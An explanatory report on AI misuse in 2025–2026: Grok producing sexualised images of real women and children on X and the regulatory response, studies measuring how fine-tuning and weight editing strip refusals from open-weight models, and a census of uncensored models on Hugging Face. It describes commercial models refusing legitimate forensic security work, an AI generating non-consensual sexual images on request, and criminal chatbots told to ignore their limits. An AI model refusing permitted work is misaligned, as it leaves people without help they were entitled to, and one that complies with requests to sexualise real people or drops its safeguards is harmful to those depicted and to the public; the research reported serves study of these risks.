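CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) gives 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from British children who believed someone had faked or altered a sexual image of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software. But each report comes from a child who knows about the picture and wants it removed, which is stronger evidence of harm than exists for anything GPT-2 wrote.

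### Grok, December 2025 to January 2026

Grok's image tool, unlike Stable Diffusion, was part of a closed service. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to have Grok edit photographs that other people had posted. Grok posted the result as a public reply, often under the original post, where the person in the picture and their followers could see it.

Use of the tool rose sharply after 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation, found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. Many users asked it to undress women or put them in sexual poses, and some asked it to do the same to children.

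The *Times* ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to identify pictures of women and one to classify whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The *Times* estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, showed sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning research group that Musk has sued, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classed about 65% as sexualised, which comes to roughly three million of the 4.6 million images from that period.

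Different definitions explain much of the gap. The *Times* counted only women and meant its estimate to be conservative. CCDH included men and children and counted underwear and swimwear as sexualised, so Musk's bikini picture would count. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* notes that CCDH also did not examine the original photographs, the requests or whether anyone had consented. An unknown share of the three million sexualised images are therefore abuse of a real person.

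The figure for children is based on much less evidence. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled that up to an estimate of about 23,000. With sampling error alone, the total could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and doubt about who looks under 18 adds to the uncertainty. Others often repeat the estimate as if it were a count. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, although CCDH's category of sexualised images is wider than the legal definition of child sexual abuse images.

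A third group, AI Forensics, found a similar overall pattern in images from an earlier week. Its report *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined over 20,000 images and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. Of those people, 81% appeared to be women. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of all the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger, but that figure includes fully dressed children. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that 95% of the posts addressed to Grok in the same data were replies to other people's posts, which fits the accounts of women who found strangers altering their photographs.

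Websites for sexual deepfakes existed well before Grok's image tool. Conger and colleagues report that one of the largest forums held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok mainly brought an existing ability into a major social network, where it was free to use and the images had a ready audience.

### What X changed, and what regulators have done since

On 8 January X limited image creation by Grok's public account to paying users. A week later it said that the account would no longer edit pictures to put real people in revealing clothing for any user, paying or not, and that Grok would block such images wherever they are illegal. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to under 10% by 13–14 January. The second change came only at the very end of that period, so the payment rule, or filters that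 X had not announced, probably caused most of the drop.

The changes applied only to X. Grok's own app and website still produced sexual images in private, often more explicit ones. Nearly 30% of the images of children that CCDH had flagged were still public a week or more later. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation by *WIRED*. By then the new filters seemed to have reduced the digital undressing of real people, but Grok's site still hosted explicit fakes of celebrities.

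Regulators have moved far more slowly than the company did. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which makes platforms responsible for limiting illegal content. Three weeks later it decided that it had no jurisdiction in this case over xAI, which makes Grok, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The Act covers chatbots only if they let users interact with each other, search the web or produce pornography, so Ofcom could pursue X more easily than xAI.

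On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and dropped, for now, the questions about protecting children from pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records no finding against X so far. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Vergnolle writes that the European Commission's own investigation still had no outcome at the start of December. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create, and she points out that X's risk reports had never mentioned Grok. Mullick (2026) reports in *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over Deepfake images* that Canada's privacy watchdog concluded in June that Grok had broken privacy law by enabling non-consensual deepfakes.

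Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, by then the owner of X and xAI, on 23 November. They argue that the companies broke consumer-protection law by promising "zero tolerance" for such images while letting Grok make them. Virginia's complaint alleges that Musk personally pressed staff to loosen the limits and that xAI's safety team had two or three people before the image tool's launch. State investigators say that shortly before the suit Grok was still turning ordinary photographs of real people into sexualised ones without asking about consent, according to Fox 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026).

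No court has tested these claims. According to Engadget's *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*, X replied that people who make such images are deliberately breaking its terms, and that it keeps adjusting its protections as they change tactics. The company has also sued one of its users for making sexual images of real people.

### Which remedies reach a downloaded model

Within days, X reduced the number of sexual images being made with Grok, though it could have acted sooner and applied the same limits to the app. Stability AI had no comparable way to restrict what people made with Stable Diffusion.

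Cleaning the training data helps only with future models. LAION withdrew its dataset after Thiel's report and published a new version in August 2024 without 2,236 suspect links, but this did not change models already trained on the old one. Even without known abuse images, a model can combine what it learns from ordinary pictures of children and from sexual images of adults, which is why Thiel suggested keeping pictures of children out of the training data of models that can draw sexual content. Stability AI had already filtered out sexual images in general for version 2 of Stable Diffusion, in November 2022. Users complained, and those who wanted explicit pictures largely stayed with version 1.5. An add-on can also teach a model some of what was filtered out, much as further training can with a text model.

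Companies can remove models from the sites that host them. Runway removed its copy of version 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, and in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, one of the largest sites for add-ons banned those depicting real people. Removal makes the files harder for casual users to find, but people who have downloaded them can upload them to a site with looser rules.

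Small sites are a problem for victims too. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament, and report that deepfake pornography affects one in six of the women. Their broad definition includes 22 members whose names or portraits appeared on pages linking to "nudifier" apps, which undress people in photographs, and others for whom only a search result remained. Manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, were online at the time. Shultz and colleagues want search engines, app stores, payment companies and web hosts to share the responsibility, because they are easier to reach than an anonymous site abroad.

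### The law in December 2026

In the UK, child sexual abuse images are illegal whether or not AI made them. Adapting a model to produce them, or passing on such a model, is now also punishable by up to five years in prison. Few other rules apply directly to a file on a private computer, and the police can enforce this one only if they find the file. Since early 2026, it has also been an offence to create or request an intimate image of an adult without their consent, and platforms have to remove such images within 48 hours. The IWF wants developers to be legally required to make models safe before release. In polling it published in March, 82% of UK adults said that the government should ensure "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. Polls rarely cover unrestricted models, but this one comes from a campaigning body, and the question gave people little reason to disagree.

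The EU's ban on nudifier systems took effect on 2 December 2026, as an amendment to its AI Act. It covers systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) describes the text agreed in May, which forbids selling a system for making such material, or putting a system on the market without reasonable measures to prevent it from doing so. The second rule could apply to a general-purpose tool like Grok. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Euronews (2026). When the ban took effect, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were protecting users from such tools.

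It is less certain how far the ban applies to open-weight models. A developer who publishes weights may have to show that it took reasonable measures, but nobody has yet settled which measures are reasonable when later users can undo them. The AI Act generally places no duties on people who use a system for purely personal purposes, so each country's criminal law governs private use. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to expressly cover misuse of open-weight models. They also criticise the EU for setting no fixed deadline for removing images, unlike Britain and the United States.

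The US deadline comes from the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Making such an image of an adult without showing it to anyone does not violate the Act. For images of children, federal law covers AI pictures that depict a real child or look like photographs of one, as well as obscene images more generally. The Constitution may limit the law's coverage of that last category. In February 2025, the federal judge in the Wisconsin case dismissed the charge of possessing obscene images because a 1969 Supreme Court ruling protects the private possession of obscene material at home. He let the charges of producing and distributing the images stand, and the government appealed the dismissal.

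## Llama models with their refusals removed: what laboratory tests measure

Unlike faked images, dangerous instructions do harm only if they work, so researchers who study text models try to measure a model's knowledge as well as whether it refuses. Much of this research uses Meta's Llama models, which come in many sizes and whose weights have been public since 2023.

### How Llama's weights became public

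In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a download link on 4chan, and copies spread quickly. Meta asked some websites to remove the copies, with little effect. Within weeks, universities and hobbyists had fine-tuned the models to follow instructions.

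In July 2023 Meta deliberately released the weights of the next generation, Llama 2, for research and most commercial uses. There was a base version and a chat version with safety training. Someone who wanted a model without refusals could start from the base version, but the chat version was far more convenient if its refusals could be removed.

In October 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported that a small amount of fine-tuning had undone the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chat model. The same month, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples did this to several chat models, and that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless examples also weakened refusals, though less. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could therefore weaken the model's safety training without meaning to.

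### A measure that multiplies knowledge by compliance

The 2023 results were mainly about compliance. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues tried to estimate how much dangerous help a model could give once it complied in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025). They tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 0.5 to 72 billion. They removed refusals by retraining models on new examples and by editing the weights directly.

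To measure knowledge, the researchers used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless in themselves, and models rarely refuse them. To get an answer even if a model refused, the researchers took whichever of the four letters the model assigned the highest probability.

To measure compliance, the researchers needed requests that a safe model should decline. They had another AI model write open-ended questions about attacks and kept the ones that a safety classifier flagged: 283 on biological weapons, 312 on chemical weapons and 516 on cyberattacks. An automated grader judged whether each reply complied.

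They then multiplied the two results:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on WMDP × compliance rate

The safety gap is the difference between this product of accuracy and compliance before and after the refusals are removed. For example, a large model that answers 85% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 5% of the harmful requests has a product of 0.85 × 0.05, or about 0.04. If someone removes its refusals and compliance rises to 95%, the product rises to about 0.81, although the model has learned nothing new. Among models that no longer refuse, the remaining differences come from knowledge, so a small model with 55% accuracy and the same 95% compliance reaches only about 0.52.

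Those are round numbers for illustration. The table gives the products for biology, calculated from the accuracy and compliance that Dombrowski and colleagues measured.

| Llama model | Unaltered | Retrained on harmful examples | Weights edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 3 billion | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| 8 billion | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
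| 405 billion | 0.03 | 0.68 | not available |

The study's main result is that the product rises with model size in both columns of stripped models. Testing only models with their refusals in place would not show this, because most of the unaltered models score close to zero whatever their size. The largest model scores below the 0.81 in the worked example because Dombrowski and colleagues could not make a good edited version of it, and the retrained version complied with only 80% of the biology requests.

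The product of accuracy and compliance doubled between the smallest and largest retrained models, but greater knowledge explains only part of the rise. Accuracy grew from 57% to 85% and compliance from 58% to 80%, and the growth in compliance accounts for nearly half of the increase. The same retraining left the small models less compliant, so the measure makes them look safer for a reason that has little to do with knowledge.

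The unaltered Llama-3.3-70B complied with 18% of the biology requests, while the other unaltered models in the table complied with 3% at most. Llama-3.1-70B, an earlier model of the same size, complied with 39%. Dombrowski and colleagues left it out of their charts because its results overlapped with the newer model's, but its unaltered product, about 0.32, nearly matches that of the retrained 1-billion model. Size alone can't explain the high compliance rates, since the 405-billion model refused almost everything.

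The Qwen models started out more compliant. The two smallest already complied with about three-quarters of the biology requests, and retraining the smallest on harmful examples lowered its compliance from 74% to 51%. The gap is narrow for the small Qwen models partly because they had few refusals to remove.

Dombrowski and colleagues also retrained the models on harmless examples, which had a much larger effect than the 2023 papers would suggest. Llama-3.1-8B complied with almost none of the biology requests at first, but with 86% after training on 1,000 harmless examples, compared with 73% after training on harmful ones. The study does not explain this result, which is more surprising because many of the harmless examples were polite refusals of harmful requests.

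### Why a multiple-choice score is a weak proxy

Choosing the right answer from four is much easier than producing it, and a model that guesses at random gets 25% on WMDP. After a standard correction for guessing, the 55% in the worked example becomes 40% and the 85% becomes 80%, so by this measure the large model has about twice as much knowledge as the small one. The product uses the raw scores, so it shows a smaller difference.

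The product also combines accuracy on harmless questions with compliance on harmful ones, and nobody checked whether the replies to the harmful questions were correct. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product overestimates the danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. They had reason to design the study this way, because a public set of dangerous questions with expert answers would itself be a hazard. But WMDP can't test whether a model would notice that an experiment had gone wrong or help someone fix it. The study also has no comparison group with a search engine, so the product doesn't measure uplift.

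People also misread WMDP scores when they quote them alone. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that models answered many questions correctly as multiple choice but refused them when the options were removed. In Llama-3.1-8B, asking for a letter seems to trigger a quick choice before the process that normally leads to a refusal begins. A high score is therefore evidence that the model can recall the material, but little evidence of whether it would explain it to someone who asked.

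A better test is to have the model do the task and check the result. *Willing but Unable* (2026) tested coding models this way by asking them to add security flaws to programs. On one set of programs, removing refusals raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 21.7% to 90%, and a 14-billion-parameter model's by about 88 percentage points. A 3-billion-parameter model had hardly refused to begin with, so removing its refusals changed almost nothing, and it still did worse than the larger ones. It often understood the instruction but could not make the change. These results support the claim about size more directly than the Llama products do, although they cover only one kind of task, and software is unusually easy to check.

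### How the 2026 tests compare

The Llama 3 models were already old by 2026, when *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues) tested more broadly how well safeguards survive tampering. The researchers took 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and altered each in nine ways. Some of these methods imitated an attacker and others a user with no bad intentions. The researchers tried many settings for each combination of model and method, and kept the most harmful result among those where the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test.

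That condition matters because a model that complies with requests can look dangerous even when it is too damaged to be of much use. Without the condition, one of the Qwen models became highly compliant, but its score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%.

Even with the condition, all 21 models reached a harm score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Five of them were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened, and defences built in before release mostly failed. In a small trial with larger models, Llama-3-70B scored 0.93 and its 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.83 after the same kind of retraining, so there is no sign that size protects a model.

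An automated grader assigns the harm score by rating whether a reply complies and how specific and convincing it is, so a confident, detailed answer can score well even if it is wrong. The University of Waterloo's press statement on the study, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, raises the possibility of step-by-step instructions for making hazardous chemicals. TamperBench supports the statement's claim about safeguards, but it doesn't show that such instructions would work. The largest model in its main test was also only about a fiftieth the size of the largest Llama.

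A smaller study from April 2026, *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026), covered a wider range of behavior. Halloran retrained and edited six models of 4 to 14 billion parameters to remove their refusals. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The removal was incomplete, and its extent varied by model. Editing cut the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B refused from 98.4% to 9.9%, but a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B still refused 70.6%, compared with 81.2% before.

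Halloran also tested help with cyberattacks, using 1,000 requests published by Meta. An AI judge rated 98.1% of the unaltered Llama-3.1-8B's replies as helpful to the attack, and 98.6% of the edited version's. In the Safety Gap study, the same unaltered model complied with 1% of the cyber requests, and the edited version with 98%. The two studies used different requests and graders, and neither tried out the attacks. A compliance rate is hard to interpret unless the requests are known, and here the choice of requests probably matters more than the state of the model's safeguards.

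It is also unclear whether developers are getting better at making refusals hard to remove. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested five pairs of older and newer models on 972 harmful requests and found no general trend towards resistance. The results varied with the model family and the method of editing the weights. With one method, Google's newer Gemma model kept 26 percentage points less refusal than the older one, while the newer model in one of the Qwen pairs kept 34 points more.

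Young's study also gives reason to distrust small differences. When he repeated the editing of two small models, deliberately changing only the random starting point, refusal rates typically moved by about 9 percentage points and once by 25. Halloran reports only one edited version of each model, so where his two methods produced close results, a repeat could easily reverse their ranking. Across 42 edited models, Young found an average refusal rate of 31.5%. In his main comparison, a classifier judged only about three-quarters of the replies that weren't refusals to be harmful. But four of eight stripped models that other people had already put online refused less than the best version he made, so models in circulation may refuse less than laboratory results suggest.

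### Skill and invented facts

Editing the weights to remove refusals seems to reduce a model's ability only slightly. A larger loss would make the edited models less of a worry. In Halloran's tests, editing lowered average performance on seven measures of general skill by 2.2%, and Young's 42 edited models ranged from 4.2 percentage points worse to 0.9 better. Dombrowski and colleagues found that edited Llama models answered trivia questions about as well as the originals.

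Retraining did more damage than editing in two of the studies. Halloran's retrained models lost 13.4% of their general skill on average, and Llama-3.1-8B became much worse at following instructions. When summarising council meetings, the retrained models made factual errors more often than the originals, by an average of 41 percentage points, while the edited models made slightly fewer errors. Both kinds did worse on a test of common misconceptions, by 8.9 points after retraining and 3.6 after editing.

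Some of this damage does not show up in a multiple-choice score. When Dombrowski and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B on harmful examples, its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions stayed at 73%, while the rated quality of its answers to harmless trivia questions fell from 93% to 70%. For the largest model, rated quality fell by only five points.

Halloran concludes that retraining is a poor way to make a capable malicious assistant. In TamperBench, however, Hossain and colleagues found that a closely related kind of retraining was usually the most harmful of their nine alterations, even though they rejected any result that reduced general skill too much. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that Halloran used one fixed recipe for every model, while Hossain and colleagues searched for the settings that produced the most harm with the least loss of skill. Someone who tunes the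 settings patiently might therefore get a more capable malicious assistant than someone careless would. This makes the TamperBench result the better guide to the worst case.

The studies also seem to conflict over the effect of training on harmless data. It weakened refusals in the Safety Gap study and in TamperBench, but Halloran used it to restore them. After editing models to remove their refusals, he trained them on a large set of ordinary instructions, and the refusals partly came back. The models also became less effective at writing prompts that make other chatbots misbehave, by an average of 37.5% according to the paper's introduction and 45.3% according to its results. Help with cyberattacks fell in only half of the models. Perhaps harmless data affects intact and stripped models differently, or perhaps the results differ because of what the training sets contained. The repair has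 little practical value for a downloaded model, since the person who removed the refusals has no reason to put them back.

### Tone and judgement

Removing refusals can also change how a model behaves on tasks it did not refuse before. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, gave models written briefings about 60 companies on the Warsaw stock exchange and asked whether each share would rise or fall. The original versions of a Gemma model and a Qwen model, and versions with refusals removed, made 21,600 predictions in total and never refused.

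The stripped versions predicted a rise more often than the originals did, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen, but none of the four versions had any skill at picking shares. When asked to criticise their own decisions, the stripped versions wrote more and used fewer words of doubt. Their stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and rose clearly in Qwen, so they were not simply bolder than the originals.

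Fafuła is an independent researcher, and his paper is a draft that covers two model families and one unusual task. Of the main predictions he wrote down beforehand, only the one about optimism held up as written. Still, an optimistic tilt of this size could matter to someone who uses a stripped model for advice and assumes that it differs from the original only in not refusing. It would also be relevant to the worry, raised after the demonstrations to Congress, that a cheerful stripped model might encourage a person who is thinking about violence. Fafuła did not test that situation, which is very different from his task involving share prices.

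Suppressing refusals may also weaken moral judgement, at least in Llama. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that it lowered a Llama model's accuracy on a set of moral questions from 75% to 60%, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect. OLMo and Qwen models showed no clear loss. One explanation is that refusal in Llama depends on a broad distinction between right and wrong, while in the other two it depends on something narrower, closer to detecting harm. The drop in Llama is about seven more wrong answers out of 48, so the result needs repeating on a larger test.

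Some apparent side effects of removing refusals have other causes. Fafuła discarded his first set of results for the stripped Gemma model because the download included an outdated supporting file that garbled the instructions before the model received them. He found the fault by checking the processed text piece by piece, which few people who download such a model would do.

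## Uncensored models on Hugging Face: how many there are and what they are used for

Hugging Face hosts thousands of uncensored models, made mostly by individuals and small teams. Researchers and journalists have counted them in several ways, with totals ranging from about 3,500 to almost 12,000. Laboratory studies test a few dozen such models at most.

### The 10a Labs census

The most detailed count is in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* by the AI security company 10a Labs (2026). It covers models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. The researchers searched for 55 terms, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything uploaded by 15 people or groups known for making many uncensored models. They found 17,727 candidates and sorted them with OpenAI's GPT-5.

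GPT-5 judged about 30% of the candidates irrelevant. The rest were 3,471 original stripped models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 models made by merging others, and 178 datasets of harmful examples. Nobody checked GPT-5's decisions against human judgements, so its error rate is unknown.

A repackaged copy is usually a compressed version of an original. Storing each weight less precisely makes the model small enough to run on a home computer, usually with little loss of quality. Originals and copies mostly come from different accounts. At least 1,055 accounts published originals and at least 1,011 published copies, but only 24% of the accounts that published originals also published copies.

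Until October 2025, makers published about 89 originals a month. In November a new program automated the work, and the average rose to about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. 10a Labs attributes 54% of the originals from early 2026 to that program. The other 46% would still be roughly 155 a month, well above the old rate, so the program may not explain the whole increase. But about a fifth of all the originals come with no information about how they were made, so the program's share could be higher.

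Most of these models are far less capable than frontier models. The most common sizes, from 3 to 8 billion parameters, account for 41% of the entries and can run on a laptop or a home graphics card. People have stripped much larger models too, but running a stripped GLM-5.3 at a workable speed takes an enormous amount of computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

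### Why deleting an original does not remove its copies

If Hugging Face deletes an original model, copies stay up under other people's accounts and sometimes on other sites. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 33% of the uncensored models it identified on Hugging Face were also on at least one of five other hosting sites.

After one site banned image-model add-ons for depicting real people, its users organised to save the files and upload them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

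Originals have an average of 2.4 copies each, but the spread is very uneven. One maker's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, while the remaining originals averaged fewer than two, and some may have none. Three accounts made 52% of all copies. 10a Labs concludes that changes at a few such accounts would affect availability more than action against the makers would. One of the three accounts, which had published 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. 10a Labs says that further copies of those models persist, but does not say how many.

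### Why the counts differ

Two academic studies from 2025 reported higher totals than 10a Labs' 3,471, mainly because they also counted copies. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched the names, tags and descriptions of text models on Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored", "jailbreak" and "roleplay", and found 8,608 entries. This method misses models whose refusals have been removed but whose listings don't use such words, and it can include role-play models whose refusals are intact.

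Lin and colleagues tried to find uncensored models that weren't labelled as such. They mapped which models were derived from which others and what datasets they were trained on, then trained a neural network to infer from these links whether a model lacked safeguards. The network classed 11,598 of the 17,104 models they examined as uncensored, and about three-quarters of those were compressed copies. Their definition also covers models that never had safeguards, such as the most downloaded model on their list, an ordinary base model from the French company Mistral.

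The press figures are closer to counts of search results than to a full count of uncensored models. WYSU reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 models in July with any of three common labels. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports more than 8,000 results for a search for "abliterated" alone.

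| Source | Models up to | What the figure includes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without safeguards, including base models and copies | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Text models that matched a list of words, including copies | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Original stripped models only | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Repackaged copies only | 8,164 |
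| WYSU | May 2026 | Models listed as "abliterated" | over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three labels | more than 6,500 |
| CBS News | after July 2026 | Search results for "abliterated" | more than 8,000 |

The figures are therefore compatible, but they can't be combined to show a trend. Lin and colleagues' total from 2025 is higher than CBS News' later one because they counted more kinds of model. Even the largest total is a small fraction of the more than two million models on Hugging Face by September 2025.

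Sokhansanj also tested whether the labels were accurate, by giving 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. (10a Labs quotes 74.1% for the modified models, a figure from an earlier draft.) So the labels are mostly accurate, although "never says no" is an exaggeration. One of the five unmodified models, a small one from DeepSeek, complied with 39%. Some of the 50 requests were unsafe only because they breached Chinese rules, such as those on "social stability".

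### Why downloads do not measure harm

The models Sokhansanj found had about 43 million recorded downloads in total, while a single popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38 million at the time. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. Someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again each time, and anyone who gets it from a friend or another site isn't counted. Hugging Face also had no download figures for about a tenth of the models.

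The definition of an uncensored model makes an even bigger difference. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in total. Five base models account for 50 million of these, and people use base models for many kinds of research and product development. Download counts also don't show what people ask the models. One person can use a single copy to defraud hundreds of people, even if a million others may never ask for anything harmful.

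### Applications built on uncensored models

Software that uses these models gives a somewhat better idea of what they are used for. 10a Labs searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. The company classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

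Both labels can mislead. "Explicitly malicious" covered applications designed for hacking, fraud or writing malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include an erotic chatbot for adults. Hacking tools also have lawful users, since companies hire specialists to break into their systems and find weak points. "Ambiguous" meant that an application could serve good or bad ends, which is true of almost any program. 10a Labs reports no harmless category, so a document summariser must fall under one of the two labels. Here too, the company relied on a single pass by an AI classifier, with no human check.

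Lin and colleagues had two security professionals spend seven days reviewing 1,045 GitHub projects. The reviewers found 229 applications that ran on uncensored models and judged most of them benign and only 14, or 6%, malicious. Eleven offered sexual role-play and three wrote sexual stories; none was a hacking tool. Some of the gap between 6% and 25% may reflect real change, because developers published many more applications after the study ended, but the two groups clearly meant different things by "malicious".

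Few of the applications seem popular. GitHub users can mark a project they like with a star, and the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of about seven each. One advertised as a malware generator had 25. These counts may understate use, since people can use a program without giving it a star, and criminals might prefer not to give one.

### Criminal services and recorded misuse

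WormGPT, a chatbot sold on a hacking forum in 2023, is the best-known criminal service. Its seller claimed that it ran on GPT-J, the base model behind GPT-4chan. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks tested two newer chatbots sold under the same name, which provides better evidence than a seller's advertisement. It concluded that one ran on Grok, a closed model, and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model. According to Cato, the sellers had instructed both models to ignore their limits, so neither service required a stripped model.

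Hackers also needed only an ordinary open-weight model for an attack that Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, documented in July 2025. Their malware sent requests to a Qwen model through Hugging Face's own service and ran the commands it returned. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to Russian state hackers. The requests resembled routine computer administration, which a model is unlikely to refuse even with its refusal training intact.

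Lin and colleagues found 32 listings involving uncensored models on three underground forums. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other 12, experienced users recommended models or taught people to build their own chatbots. The listings show interest in erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. The sellers' claims about their products are unverified, and nobody has recorded what their customers went on to do.

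Lin and colleagues have firmer evidence about services on the open web. They identified 52 websites running on uncensored models, more than half by monitoring their network traffic. Thirty-seven of the sites offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play site had over 14,000 active users, and journalists had earlier reported that it held prompts describing child sexual abuse. The site hid the origin of its two uncensored models by renaming them. It charged extra for mainstream models such as GPT-4, so the lack of restrictions was not its only attraction.

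The remaining reports of misuse are anecdotal. WYSU cites research by Alice, an AI security company, which saw a cybercrime forum user ask how to get AI help with scam calls. Another user recommended the program that automatically removes refusals. Several people on X said they had used models with their refusals removed to make pornography, and someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI about explosives. Nobody has confirmed which models these people used, or whether the forum user made any scam calls.

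The Wisconsin prosecution involved an image model, Stable Diffusion. Public cases in which police or a court identified an uncensored text model are hard to find. This scarcity is only weak evidence that such crimes are rare, because investigators would have to seize and examine a suspect's computer to learn which model the suspect had used.

### Lawful uses

Safety research is the best-documented lawful use of models whose refusals have been removed. The laboratory studies of Llama and Qwen and the demonstrations for members of Congress all depended on such models.

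Defenders of open models cite cybersecurity more than any other use. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that misclassified the investigation as an attack. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？* (华, 2026) reports that the company reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days, and that none of the stolen passwords in the records left its systems.

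The episode is well documented, although much of the detail comes from Hugging Face, which has a stake in open models. The episode also has limited relevance to stripped models, because GLM-5.2 did the job with its original training. It shows that strict refusals can get in defenders' way and that having a model they control helps them.

Businesses have begun to sell uncensored models for security testing. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that offers a modified GLM-5.3 for testing computer defences. One of its founders says defenders need to imitate attackers to move quickly. Some security firms find such models valuable, but others prefer to fine-tune ordinary ones, so the benefit is disputed within the industry. The company had no robust identity checks when it launched, so attackers could sign up as easily as defenders.

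There is even less evidence that law enforcement uses uncensored models. Samuel Hunter of NCITE told NPR that police may use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks, but he didn't name any force that does.

Fiction and role-play are far more visible. Lin and colleagues used makers' tags and descriptions to link 3,446 models to sexual role-play, 2,369 to sexual storytelling and 390 to medical advice and anatomy, with some models in more than one group. These figures reflect what makers intend their models for. Much of the resulting fiction is presumably legal, but nobody has examined what users write.

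### The makers' case and the reply

The developer of a program that automates the removal of safety training calls such training "censorship" and says that removing it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". He told NPR that letting a few large companies set the limits creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He regards criminal use as unavoidable because AI models are tools. He also says that most of the demand is for legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026).

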